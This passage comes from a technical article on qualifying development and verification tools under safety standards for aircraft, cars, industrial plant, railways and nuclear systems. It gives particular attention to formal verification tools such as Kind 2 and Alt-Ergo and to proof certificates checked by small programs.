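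The team then looks for anything in its process that would reveal each failure. Suppose it has told its reviewers to leave array bounds to the analyzer, and its tests only compare steering commands with the expected ones. Most out-of-bounds writes would not change the steering commands in the tests, so the team has little reason to expect anyone to notice one that the analyzer misses. It therefore rates detection TD3, which puts the analyzer at TCL3. At ASIL D, the team would normally validate the analyzer or buy one that the vendor developed to a safety standard.

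Now suppose the team also builds a version of the program that checks every array access as it runs and stops if one is out of bounds, and repeats all its tests on this version. If the team has high confidence that these tests will expose whatever the analyzer missed, the rating becomes TD1. The analyzer then drops to TCL1 and needs no qualification, although nobody has changed it or learned anything new about it. If the team has only medium confidence, the analyzer is at TCL2.

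### How likely is "highly likely"?

The standard gives no figure for the high degree of confidence that TD1 requires, and Siemens calls the TD rating subjective. One team might accept tests that catch 90 percent of the defects the analyzer misses, while another might insist on 99 percent. Both teams would record TD1, but if the analyzer missed 10 defects over the project, an average of 1 would get past the first team's tests and 0.1 past the second team's.

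In the notation of the avionics example, the TD rating is a judgment about *t* alone, the share of the tool's misses that later checks also miss. If *t* is low enough, an analyzer that misses half of all defects gets the same TCL1 as one that misses hardly any. The rating also doesn't depend on *D*, the number of defective artifacts. If a team receives ten times as many defective modules, ten times as many defects would get through, but the team has no reason under clause 11 to rate the analyzer differently.

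In the steering example, *t* could easily be higher than the team thinks. The special version of the program stops only when a test drives an index out of bounds. If the bad write happens only when a sensor sends an unusually long message, and no tester thought to send one, the program will pass. The analyzer may have missed the same case because it involved an unusual path through the code.

Bagnara offers evidence that tests of a compiled program can be much less thorough than they look, which weakens a common argument for leaving the compiler unqualified. Unit tests that reach 100 percent of a strict coverage measure on the source code may reach only 50 to 80 percent on the machine instructions that the compiler produces. In one example, a single test covers all of a short function that contains one loop. When the compiler translates the function directly, the test also covers every instruction.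 With heavy optimization, the compiler splits the loop into several versions for different input sizes, and the test never runs some of them. The test would miss a compiler fault in those versions, although the coverage report shows 100 percent.

A TD1 rating for a compiler may still be right, because a project also has integration tests and road tests. A team could test its rating, for example by planting defects the analyzer is likely to miss and counting how many the later step finds. ISO 26262 instead relies mainly on a written rationale and an independent review of the documents.

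### Analyzing a whole tool chain

A car project may use dozens of tools, and each can serve as a check on others. The paper *ISO 26262*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, describes how to record these relationships in a model and use it to calculate each tool's confidence level (TCL). The model lists each tool, its uses, the files that pass between tools, the errors that could occur and the measures against each error. The error with the weakest measures against it determines the tool's TCL.

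Their example has three tools: one that prepares and manages tests, a compiler, and a board that runs the compiled program. If the compiler corrupts the product code, the tests will probably reveal it, because the results will differ from the expected values. But the compiler also translates the test program. If it corrupts that program, a failed test could turn into a pass, and nothing else in the chain would reveal the error. Similarly, if the test tool overstates coverage, engineers will not know that some code is untested.

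To close these gaps, the paper suggests running the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool. Slotosch and colleagues warn that the alternatives must be independent, since two compilers may contain the same commercial component for reading source code. The analysis software also rejects some claims automatically. For instance, it rejects a claim that one tool checks another if no file passes between them.

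The authors applied the method to a real automotive tool chain with 37 tools and 136 separate uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and needed qualification. After the team added extra checks and restrictions, 10 of these dropped to TCL1 and the other was at TCL2.

The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, with an average of two. For comparison, the authors used a published list of default ratings, which covered 25 of the tools and took an hour, but left 12 needing qualification. At an assumed 10 days per qualification, those 12 would take 120 days, while analyzing the 25 tools and qualifying one would take 60. The time saved depends on the assumed 10 days, which the authors consider low for a tool without a ready-made kit. If good kits cut qualification to 4 days per tool, the 12 qualifications would take 48 days, less than the 54 needed to analyze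 the 25 tools and qualify one.

Four of the five authors worked for Validas, the company that developed the analysis software. A more serious limitation is that the paper counts qualifications avoided, not errors caught. Many of the extra checks were "quick wins" that took little effort, such as having someone read the log file to confirm that the compiler ran with the right options. An engineer might do this carefully the first few times and then begin to skim. The analysts and engineers estimated how well such checks would work, but the paper reports no measurements.

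A model can also leave out an error, and an unlisted error cannot raise a tool's TCL. Wildmoser and colleagues acknowledge that completeness can hardly be measured in practice, because nobody knows all the ways a tool can fail. They suggest comparing methods of listing errors against failures that users have already found, which would at least show which method misses fewer.

Vendors sometimes do this analysis for the customer and sell a set of tools that are each rated TCL1 when used in a prescribed order. Siemens cautions that the rating is invalid if the customer's process differs even slightly from the prescribed one.

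### Industrial plant: the three classes of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has a simpler scheme. It sorts what it calls off-line support tools, meaning tools that help to develop the safety system but do not run in it, into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable program, directly or indirectly. The examples include text editors and design tools that do not generate code.
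- T2 tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the program. The examples include static analyzers and tools that measure test coverage.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the program, as an optimizing compiler does.

The team must justify its choice of tools. For T2 and T3 tools, it must also assess how much it relies on each tool and how the tool's failures could affect the program, and take measures against those failures. For T3 tools, it needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Later checks in a project do not change a tool's class. Slotosch and colleagues object that the standard looks at each tool in isolation and gives a team no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool.

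EL-Sayed, of the testing company UL Solutions, criticizes the scheme for treating T1 tools as harmless. A drawing tool that generates no code is T1, so it needs no qualification and no risk analysis. Suppose the engineers of the flight guidance system draw their mode diagram correctly, but the tool loses the "deactivate" signal from heading to navigation when it saves the file. A programmer who works from the saved diagram will write faulty code. Under ISO 26262, the same tool would be TI2, because its failure could put a fault into the product.

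EL-Sayed also complains that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the SIL, and that the standard requires no analysis of tool risks. The second complaint is overstated, because Lawford quotes a clause that requires an assessment of failure mechanisms for T2 and T3 tools.

The evidence teams offer can be thin. In a sample compliance table that EL-Sayed presents for a SIL 2 product, the entry for "increased confidence from use" is a single sentence saying that the compiler is highly regarded in the industry and that the developers have used it successfully on many projects. The entry doesn't include the compiler's version, the number of projects or a list of known faults.

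### What the next edition of IEC 61508 would change

The third edition replaces the three classes with a scheme closer to that of ISO 26262. IEC (2025) circulated a draft with a binding new annex on confidence in tools. EL-Sayed presented the details of the scheme in November 2024, and the final figures may differ.

The draft scheme combines three ratings. The tool impact class (TIC) is 3 for tools that transform or generate software, 2 for tools that detect errors, and 1 for tools whose errors matter little compared with human errors. The functional safety impact runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how critical the function is. Tool error detection again has three levels, and the result is a required level of confidence in the tool's usage, from TUS-1 to TUS-4, with 4 the strictest:

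| Functional safety impact | Checker (TIC2): TD1 | TD2 | TD3 | Generator (TIC3): TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At TUS-1, the draft highly recommends only a usage plan and user documentation. At TUS-2, it adds an assessment of the tool in the environment where the team will use it, configuration control, management of known problems and a history of use, which is only recommended at TUS-3 and TUS-4. At TUS-3, it adds specifications for the tool and evidence that the tool meets them. At TUS-4, it adds evidence about the tool's internal design, including module tests with coverage measurements.

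The draft also defines detection levels by where the team detects the tool's errors, rather than by "high" or "medium" confidence. A use is TD1 if the team detects errors on the tool's direct input or output, TD2 if it detects them on data derived from these, and TD3 if it does neither. Assessors are much more likely to agree on where a check takes place than on how confident they feel, but the location is a poor guide to the check's quality. A hurried reading of the analyzer's report would count as TD1, while a month of thorough testing on the compiled program would count as TD2.

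### Railways, nuclear power and medical devices

The European railway standard EN 50128 uses the same tool classes, T1 to T3, as IEC 61508, and so does its 2023 successor, EN 50716. For tools that replace manual work, the 2011 edition of EN 50128, as quoted by Bagnara, says the team can show that the output is sound by the same steps it would use if a person had produced it. The team can also use other methods if it argues that the software's integrity does not suffer. This is close to the avionics principle of equivalent confidence. For railway tools, EL-Sayed also mentions evidence that a tool has built-in means of preventing or detecting its own errors, such as redundant code.

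This approach is more useful for generators than for checkers. A second engineer can review generated code as if a colleague had written it, but has to repeat the analysis to check a model checker's "true" result.

IEC 60880, which covers software for the most important safety functions in nuclear power, has no numbered tool levels. The evidence it requires for a tool depends on the tool's type, how dependable the tool needs to be and whether it could introduce faults. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, has no tool classes either. It requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality system in proportion to its risk.

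### When the new editions are due

The new edition of IEC 61508's software part is nearly finished. IEC (2026) closed the vote on the final text on November 13, 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition.

ISO 26262 is further behind. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft third edition of Part 8 on October 14, 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. ISO has not announced a publication date. In July 2026, *Automotive Standards Update*, from the consultancy Omnex, predicted publication in the second quarter of 2028. But it expected the ballot to start at the end of 2027, about a year later than it did, so publication in 2027 is possible. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out, so many projects will continue to use the 2018 rules for some years.

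### The flight guidance model checker under each standard

Suppose engineers in each industry used the same model checker on something like the flight guidance mode logic, built at their industry's strictest level. In the first case, they drop the review of the model but still test the compiled program. In the second, they also drop the relevant tests.

| Standard | Review dropped, tests kept | Review and tests dropped |
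|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, level A | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, depending on how likely the tests are to reveal a miss | TCL3 |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition, SIL 4 | T2 | T2 |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition, highest impact | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| EN 50128 and EN 50716, SIL 4 | T2 | T2 |
| IEC 60880 | no numbered level | no numbered level |

If the team drops the tests, the tool is rated TCL3 under ISO 26262 even if engineers still review the source code against the model, because a review against the model can't catch the model's own errors. If the model lets heading and navigation be active together, a careful reviewer will confirm that the code does the same. In the draft of IEC 61508, the tests count as TD2 because they run on a program derived from the model, and the rating without them is TD3.

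Avionics and automotive standards can rank the same tools in opposite orders. Lawford classified two tools under both standards for use on the most critical software, assuming a typical development process for each industry. A safety analysis tool built on model checkers was rated TQL-5, the least demanding level in avionics, but TCL3, the most demanding in cars. A tool that generates code from tables was rated TQL-1, the most demanding level in avionics, but TCL1 in cars, which needs no qualification. Lawford calls this work preliminary.

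The ratings reverse because DO-178C gives most weight to what a tool can do to the software, while ISO 26262 gives most weight to whether anyone would notice the tool's error. A code generator can insert an error, but engineers will compile, run and test the generated code, so they have many chances to find it. If a model checker wrongly reports that a property holds, they have nothing to test. The difference is smaller in practice than these ratings suggest, because an avionics team that reviews the generated code does not have to qualify the generator either.

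The standards also differ on whether severity matters. For a checker that replaces only its own activity, DO-178C requires TQL-5 at every software level from A to D. In ISO 26262, a higher ASIL does not change the TCL but makes the recommended methods stricter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treats T2 tools the same at every SIL, while the draft third edition raises the required level from TUS-1 to TUS-3 for a checker whose errors nothing else would detect.

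The sharpest disagreement is over two unqualified tools that check the same thing. Suppose a team runs two independent model checkers on the mode logic and accepts the result only if both report "true". Lawford concludes that neither ISO 26262 nor DO-330, read literally, would require the team to qualify either tool, whereas IEC 61508 apparently still would. Pothon, writing about avionics, gives no credit for a pair of unqualified tools. ISO 26262 lets the team rate each model checker TD1 because the other would probably expose its errors, which puts both at TCL1. The team then does not have to test either tool, and the rating depends entirely on the assumption that the two do not make the same mistakes.

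## What evidence qualifies a formal verification tool?

These standards assign a tool's level based on how it could affect the software and whether its mistakes would be noticed, so a tool that proves a property for every possible case gets the same level as one that tests a few thousand cases. Avionics has a supplement for formal methods, DO-333, which covers the soundness of the method and leaves bugs in the tool to DO-330. The automotive standard has no such supplement. The organizers of the Schloss Dagstuhl seminar on formal tools found that it can therefore demand more of a formal tool than avionics does, although it may otherwise be less strict.

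Formal tools belong to three families:

- Model checking searches every behavior that a model of the system allows, as in the flight guidance example.
- Abstract interpretation follows a program using approximations, such as ranges, that are certain to include every value the real program could produce.
- Theorem proving derives a statement about a program from axioms and rules of logic, often with an engineer's help.

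### What DO-333 requires

Until DO-333 appeared alongside DO-178C in 2011, an applicant who wanted credit for a proof had to justify it to the regulator as an alternative method. DO-333 removed that requirement, as NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains, but the applicant must show that the method is sound.

Cofer says the typical evidence is peer-reviewed academic papers. For example, *Automatic Qualification of Abstract Interpretation-based Static Analysis Tools* (Ferdinand and Kästner, 2013) cites, for the static analyzer Astrée, the 1977 paper in which Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation, along with later work on particular kinds of approximation. Ferdinand and Kästner work for AbsInt, which sells Astrée. Vendors often collect such references for their customers, and MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* lists them among the contents of the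 company's qualification kit.

The Dagstuhl organizers thought it unrealistic to expect avionics engineers to make the argument without expert help. Researchers may understand the limits of each method, but they seldom write them down in one place. For instance, *ESBMC*, a survey of the model checker of that name (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), describes bounded model checking, which examines only the first *k* steps of a program. If *k* is 20, a team can rely on the method to show that no error occurs within 20 steps, but not that no error ever occurs, because one could first appear at step 21. A paper that proves the method sound for the first claim is therefore not evidence for the second.

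*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that, under the avionics rules, results obtained on source code apply to the executable program only if the team can also show that the compilation can be trusted.

### How a sound method in a faulty program passes both tests

Suppose the flight guidance team wants to prove that exactly one steering mode is always active, and its model checker uses induction. Let *I*(*s*) mean that the mode logic can start in state *s*, *T*(*s*, *s*′) that it can move from *s* to *s*′ in one step, and *P*(*s*) that exactly one steering mode is active in *s*. The tool checks two things:

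1. If *I*(*s*), then *P*(*s*).
2. If *P*(*s*) and *T*(*s*, *s*′), then *P*(*s*′).

If both hold, *P* is true in every state the logic can reach. This argument is standard, so the team can easily show that the method is sound.

To save time, the tool first removes parts of the model that it classifies as irrelevant to *P*. It can do this safely by letting a removed signal take any value. But suppose a bug makes the tool fix a signal at "off" whenever the signal reaches the mode logic through an intermediate block. In the flight guidance model, the signal that transfers control from one pilot to the other passes through such a block. Suppose also that a design error allows a transfer to leave two steering modes active.

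The tool now analyzes a model in which no transfer ever happens. Both checks succeed, and it reports "true". The published proof is still correct, because the property holds for the model that the tool analyzed. The tool also passed its qualification tests, because the test diagrams were small and connected every switch directly to the modes. The team has met the requirements for a sound method and a tested tool, but the tool has missed the defect.

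A better set of tests could have caught the bug. DO-330 also requires the team to validate the tool against the project's needs. A trial on the full diagram with a planted transfer error would have exposed the bug, but only if the team had thought to plant that particular error.

Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, lists nine things that someone who relies on a model checker has to trust. A paper on soundness supports two of them, the logic and the algorithms. The engineers are responsible for a third, that the model and properties describe the real system. The other six concern the program: its translation of the model into an internal form, its implementation of the algorithms, its external components, its compilation, the computer it runs on, and the way it reads input and reports results. Qualification tests exercise all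 six together, but only on the inputs the testers chose.

Some developers try to make the program match the method more closely. Ferdinand and Kästner say that AbsInt automatically generates the core of its analyzers from mathematical specifications, which leaves less hand-written code that could contain errors. They also describe how the company checks aiT, a tool that computes an upper bound on a program's running time. The bound depends on a model of the processor, and no proof about the method can show that the model matches the physical chip.

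The simplest check is to run the program and confirm that the computed bound is at least as long as the measured time. But an overestimate in one part of the program may hide an underestimate in another. If two parts really take 100 microseconds each and the tool computes bounds of 80 and 150, the total looks safe even though the first bound is wrong. AbsInt therefore also records events inside the processor and checks that their exact order is one the model predicts. For one avionics program, the recording ran to about 9.5 million lines. Ferdinand and Kästner do not report how many mismatches these checks have found, but the method doesn't depend on testers guessing where the errors are.

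### NASA's simulated qualification of Kind 2

In 2014, few formal tools had been qualified. NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the FAA, commissioned two studies to find out whether qualifying them was feasible. Both studies ran until 2016 and simulated qualifications outside any aircraft program.

Rockwell Collins led one of the studies, with the University of Iowa as its partner. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017), in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, identify several obstacles:

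- Most aerospace developers do not know which formal tools suit which problems.
- The tools demand different levels of expertise.
- Most practicing engineers do not understand soundness well.
- Most people who build formal tools do not know the certification requirements.

The team then prepared a qualification package for Kind 2, an open-source model checker from Iowa, and used it on the mode logic from the earlier flight guidance study. Kind 2 reads models written in the Lustre language. A Rockwell Collins tool translated the mode diagram into Lustre, and engineers translated the written requirements by hand. Kind 2 then either confirmed each property or produced a counterexample.

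The team claimed credit for objectives such as showing that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and compliant with the high-level requirements, and that the algorithms are accurate. All the claimed objectives come from a single DO-178C table, on verifying the design. Wagner and colleagues offer an unofficial rule of thumb that a tool probably falls under criterion 2 if its results serve objectives from several tables. Kind 2 fell under criterion 3 and needed TQL-5.

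The qualification package for Kind 2 had to meet the 14 objectives for TQL-5. Most of the work went into defining the Tool Operational Requirements and verifying that Kind 2 met them. The test cases are organized by the features of the modeling language, according to *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026). If a project's models contain only simple numbers and on/off signals, the team need not qualify the tool's handling of arrays and records.

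Testing a language one feature at a time is sensible, but it can miss faults that appear only when features combine, like the signal and the intermediate block in the example above. The 2026 paper instead uses tests that combine features systematically. It treats the behavior of Simulink, the program in which engineers draw such models, as correct and checks whether the model checkers' results match it.

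Wagner and colleagues present their package as a pattern for others to follow. It shows that a team can assemble TQL-5 evidence for a research tool. TQL-4 would be harder, and Wagner and colleagues warn that academic groups may not have the development records it requires. An industrial user might also find TQL-5 harder than this team did, because two of Kind 2's developers took part in the study.

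The package doesn't cover the translation of the diagram into a model for Kind 2, because the study excluded the translation tools. If the translator omitted a transition, Kind 2 would prove the property for the wrong model. The translator adds nothing to the flight software, but its errors could cause the team to miss a defect, so a real project would have to qualify it or check its output.

The project's final report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), proposes ways around the obstacles it identifies. It also explores an alternative in which Kind 2 produces a proof certificate and the team qualifies only the simpler program that checks it.

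### The Kestrel study of Java PathFinder and CodeHawk

Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT). *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, divides the work into three tasks. The team assessed theoretical soundness problems that might affect the qualification of three categories of formal tool, simulated the qualification of two tools, and investigated ways to reduce the risks of using formal tools in a chain.

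The tools were Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine for building static analyzers. As in the Kind 2 study, the team produced reports and sample qualification documents, which NASA released for applicants and regulators to use. The final report is meant as guidance, and neither it nor the Kind 2 study can show how a regulator would respond to such a package in a real project.

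The task on chains addresses the kind of gap that the Kind 2 package left open. Lawford describes a tool that checks tables of requirements by sending the same questions to two different provers. Lawford argues that even if neither prover needs qualification because they check each other, the program around them does. That program generates both provers' questions from the same stored copy of the table, so if it has stored a row wrongly, the provers will give matching answers about the wrong table.

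### What Airbus has claimed credit for

Industry was using formal tools for credit well before DO-333. Airbus began transferring them to its development teams in 2001. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, a paper from the years when the committee was still drafting DO-178C, report that the company had qualified three of them as verification tools under DO-178B:

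- Caveat, which proves that functions written in C meet their low-level requirements
- aiT, which bounds the running time of each task
- Stackanalyzer, which bounds the memory that each task needs for its stack

Airbus uses Caveat in place of unit tests. While designing the software, engineers write the requirements for each function in a logical language. Once a programmer has written the function, Caveat works backward through the code to find what must be true at the start for the requirement to hold at the end. For example, if a function doubles a command and the result must not exceed 30, the command must not exceed 15. Caveat then tries to prove that every permitted input meets this condition, sometimes with an engineer's help.

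The evidence for the tool itself was ordinary. Souyris and colleagues write that qualification in practice means choosing representative cases and checking that the tool gives the expected results.

Airbus had more difficulty showing that proofs could replace tests. A proof covers every execution of a function, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. If the function also changes a variable that no property mentions, all the proofs may succeed even though nobody checked that change. Airbus therefore used proofs and reviews to argue to the authorities that its set of properties was complete. Because Caveat reads source code, Airbus also needed analysis to show that the properties still held after compilation. Better tests of Caveat would not have supplied these arguments, because they concern how Airbus used the tool.

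Lawford reads criterion 2 to mean that replacing unit tests with a proof would now require the proof tool to be qualified to TQL-4 at levels A and B. Souyris and colleagues never expected proof to replace testing completely, partly because Airbus often develops a new computer along with the software, so tests on the real hardware also find faults in the computer.

Astrée looks for run-time errors such as division by zero. It could analyze half a million lines of Airbus control software with almost no false alarms, after its developers had specialized it for one family of programs. Airbus was still validating it for future use when this result was reported. By 2013, AbsInt was selling a qualification kit for Astrée with operational requirements, a test plan and automated tests, as well as separate reports on how the company developed the tool.

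The most detailed account of a qualification is Tinelli's description of Alt-Ergo, a solver that Airbus used for the A350. A solver of this type (an SMT solver) decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Airbus used it together with Frama-C, a set of tools for analyzing C programs, to verify C code for pre-flight inspection. The qualification package contained:

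- a 65-page description of the qualified parts, with their rules of inference and precise requirements for each part
- a version of the solver that records which requirements each run exercises
- about 600 tests of whether the results were correct and whether the tests covered the requirements

The developers also switched off every feature they had not qualified. The work took two or three person-months and led them to review all the code and improve some of it.

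Qualification material is also available for other formal tools. Wagner and colleagues mention a DO-178C kit for Polyspace, MathWorks's static analyzer, but a kit does not show which objectives a customer has claimed. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar also heard about qualification work on the SPARK tools, which prove properties of programs written in a restricted form of Ada.

### Should formal tools face a higher bar?

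Cofer told researchers that they overestimated what qualification demands. The Dagstuhl organizers wanted to give academics the same message, and Lawford hoped to show them that qualification "might not be that hard". At TQL-5, the team doesn't have to show that the tool's internal reasoning is correct.

The argument for stricter qualification is that proof tools offer stronger assurance than human review. A reviewer who finds no problem may have missed one, but a "true" result from a model checker means that no violation is possible, if the tool is correct. Engineers may reasonably give that result more weight and look less carefully afterwards. A modest set of tests cannot justify that much trust in a complicated tool, and Tinelli notes that people still find bugs in mature solvers. An error in a solver also affects every tool that relies on it.

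The argument against a higher standard rests on the principle of equivalent confidence. If the rules make a tool too expensive to qualify, engineers will go back to reading diagrams by eye. The Dagstuhl organizers agreed with this argument, although they admitted that a higher standard was tempting.

Whether stricter qualification reduces the number of missed defects depends largely on how good the tool already is and how many teams would stop using it. Suppose reviewers miss 30 percent of defective models, a tool with TQL-5 evidence misses 5 percent, and stricter qualification would cut that to 1 percent. If every team uses the tool under the current rules, 50 of every 1,000 defective models get through. If half the teams return to manual review under stricter rules, 155 get through. The stricter rules reduce the total only if at least about 86 percent of teams keep using the tool. If the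 tool misses 25 percent of defective models under the current rules, that threshold falls to about 17 percent.

These figures are invented, and TQL-5 does not require measuring the real ones. The argument against stricter requirements is therefore strongest for a tool with a good record on realistic models, and weak for a new tool that has passed only its vendor's tests. It is also stronger when the later checks remain, as under criterion 3, than when a team uses the proof to drop them.

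Cofer took a position between the two sides, wanting to keep the high assurance that researchers aim for without making it a condition of qualification. Cofer also saw a mismatch between the evidence that the rules require and the "right way" to establish confidence in a formal tool. One possibility Cofer raised was a version of DO-330 adapted to formal methods, which could require different evidence rather than simply more of it.

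Tinelli calls traditional qualification "infeasible" for the major solvers, which seems to contradict Cofer, but the two have different kinds of evidence in mind. Alt-Ergo has about 10,000 lines of code, and its package describes the solver's internal rules. The major solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines. If the effort grew in proportion to code size, the largest would need about 15,000 tests and 50 to 75 person-months. An aircraft manufacturer could afford that once, but perhaps not for every new version.

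The Kind 2 qualification package avoids most of this work by testing the model checker as a black box. Kind 2's most complicated components are the large solvers it relies on. TQL-5 does not require the team to examine them separately, which is partly why qualifying a tool like this is feasible.

### Requalifying a tool that keeps changing

The developers of Alt-Ergo qualified version 0.94, and Tinelli says they would have to repeat the work for any later version. This is a serious problem for research tools, whose developers keep adding to them. Dantas and colleagues, writing in May 2026, list compliance with safety standards among the open challenges for ESBMC, and their history of the tool shows how much it has changed. ESBMC entered its first competition in 2012 as version 1.17. Version 5.0, in 2018, re-engineered almost every component, and by 2025 the tool had reached version 7.7. It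 now has nine language front ends and can use six solvers, which other groups develop on their own schedules.

If an avionics team had qualified ESBMC in 2017, most of the program its evidence described would have been gone a year later. The team could have kept the old version, since aircraft programs often freeze their tools for years, but it would have missed later bug fixes. If one of those fixes corrected a false "true" verdict, the team would have had to requalify the new version or avoid the faulty feature. It could, for instance, have removed the feature from the tool's operational requirements and switched it off, as Alt-Ergo's developers did with everything they had not qualified.

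ESBMC has won 35 awards at the annual software verification competition, which offers some reassurance, though one of the survey's three authors is the tool's lead developer. Competitions give developers regular outside feedback on whether their tools' verdicts are correct. But a good result applies only to the version entered and the competition's programs, so a team would still need evidence for its own version and its own code.

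Automation reduces the work each tool update requires. MathWorks supplies automated test procedures for its tools, which users can rerun on the installed version to check the results. This may be most of the work if the tool's behavior should not have changed. But if the new version handles arrays differently or calls a different solver, someone still has to decide whether the old tests cover the change, because rerunning them cannot establish that.

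## Can a small checker be qualified in place of a complex tool?

A model checker that reports "false" supplies a counterexample, which an engineer can replay. When it reports "true", it usually supplies no evidence, so the team has to trust the whole program, including solvers of 100,000 lines or more that other groups maintain. A tool could instead record why it reached its verdict in a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check. The team would then qualify only the simpler program. If a bug made the model checker wrongly report "true", no valid proof would exist, and the simpler program would reject any certificate the model checker produced.

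The alternative to using certificates is to prove the model checker itself correct. Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, decided against this for Kind 2, the model checker in NASA's simulated qualification. The effort would be enormous, and the developers would have to redo proofs whenever they changed the program. Certificates take much less human work, but the team has to generate and check one for every property it proves.

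### What the certificate states

In the simplest case, Kind 2's certificate is an inductive invariant, a statement that passes both checks in the earlier induction example. It is true in every starting state, and whenever it is true in a state, it is also true in every state one step later.

Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the team wants to prove that it never equals 7. This property is true but not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and the next value, 7, does not. The counter never reaches 5, but the property alone doesn't rule that out. The statement "the counter is even" is inductive, since 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. It also implies that the counter is never 7. Finding such a statement for a real system may take hours of searching, but checking it is much simpler.

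The full certificate is a pair (*k*, φ), where φ is the statement and *k* is the number of consecutive states in which the check may assume φ. The counter's certificate is (1, "the counter is even"). If the counter can't be negative, (4, "the counter is not 7") also works, because the first four values are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the four values before 7 would have to be −1, 1, 3 and 5, which is impossible.

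To confirm that a certificate establishes a property *P*, someone has to check three things:

1. φ holds in the first *k* states of every run.
2. If φ holds in *k* consecutive states, it holds in the next one.
3. φ implies *P*.

Kind 2 runs several search methods at once and combines their results, so a raw certificate may contain hundreds of statements that the proof doesn't need. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore had the tool simplify each certificate first. In one benchmark it removed 236 of 243 statements, and in another it cut *k* from 36 to 2.

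### How the checker gets a proof it can read

On a real model, the three checks are too long to do by hand. Kind 2 gives them to an SMT solver, which checks whether the assumptions could be true and the conclusion false. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" all three times, the certificate is valid. But the team then has to trust the solver, which is also large and complicated.

Mebsout and Tinelli therefore used CVC4, a solver that can output proofs in a language called LFSC. Each step of a proof cites a rule from a fixed list. For instance, one rule in Tinelli's talk derives *a* = *c* from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. The LFSC checker reads the rules and checks that each step has the form its rule requires, without doing any search. If any step fails, it rejects the proof. Mebsout and Tinelli added rules for induction, which let Kind 2 combine the solver's separate proofs into a single proof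 that *P* always holds.

The checker has 5,300 lines of code, and the rules take up another 444. The major solvers are roughly 20 to 50 times as long as the checker.

### The translation into logic

The engineers wrote their model in the Lustre language, but the proof is about Kind 2's internal version of it. Kind 2 produces that version by translating the model into logic and simplifying it, partly by removing whatever seems irrelevant to the property. During this stage, the faulty model checker in the earlier example fixed the pilot transfer signal at "off". A certificate would not have exposed that bug, because the checker would accept a valid proof about the reduced model.

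Kind 2 guards against such errors by comparing its translation with that of JKind, a separate Lustre model checker from Rockwell Collins. It builds a combined system that feeds the same inputs to both translations, then tries to prove that they always agree on whether *P* is true. This produces a second certificate, which goes through the same solver and checker. With the transfer bug, JKind's version could reach a state with two active steering modes that Kind 2's could not, so the proof would fail.

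The second certificate shows that the translations agree about the property, but they could both be wrong. Mebsout and Tinelli assume that the two tools have no identical defects. The tools have different authors and are written in different programming languages, which makes a shared coding error unlikely. But Kind inspired JKind's design, and both teams could have misread the same passage in the definition of Lustre. Neither certificate covers the translation from the mode diagram into Lustre, because it happens before either tool runs.

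### Cost, coverage and steps taken on trust

Mebsout and Tinelli tried the method on academic and industrial models with properties that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. They generated and checked a proof of the property for about 80 percent of these models, and a complete proof that included the translation for 60 percent. Most failures came from gaps in CVC4's ability to write proofs. The whole process generally took at most about ten times as long as proving the property alone.

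Certificates for harder models can take hours to check. In Tinelli's preliminary results from 2015, Kind 2 took 3,342 seconds to prove the properties of one large model and 5,581 seconds to generate the certificate. The solver Z3 then took 10,628 seconds, almost three hours, to check it.

A missing certificate creates extra work but is safe, because the team knows it has to review the model some other way. A more serious weakness was a rule called "trust_f", from which any formula follows. CVC4 could use it wherever it could not yet produce a proper proof. The checker would accept such a step whether it was true or false, so some of the proofs in the 80 percent may have had gaps. Mebsout and Tinelli described the rule as a temporary limitation.

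According to *Proof Certificates*, a page of Kind 2's current documentation, the tool has moved to CVC4's successor, cvc5, but ten years later its proofs still contain holes by default, in the form of "trust" steps. Users can now ask for smaller holes, but the proofs then become orders of magnitude larger, take longer to generate and check, and are likely to contain more holes. Another option saves memory by splitting a proof into short lemmas and erasing each one after the checker has verified it.

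Tinelli explains in *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* that speed and coverage have long been the main obstacles to producing proofs, and developers often disabled many of a solver's more sophisticated techniques to get proofs at all. The recent changes to Kind 2 make detailed proofs more practical, but a team seeking certification credit would still have to deal with the holes in them. The team could require the checker to reject any proof that contains a hole, though it would then accept fewer proofs, or have an engineer review each trusted step.

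### What a team gains by qualifying the checker

In work for NASA, Wagner and colleagues explored qualifying the certificate checker instead of Kind 2. This does not change the required qualification level. Both programs can fail to detect errors but cannot introduce them, so both fall under criterion 3 and need TQL-5.

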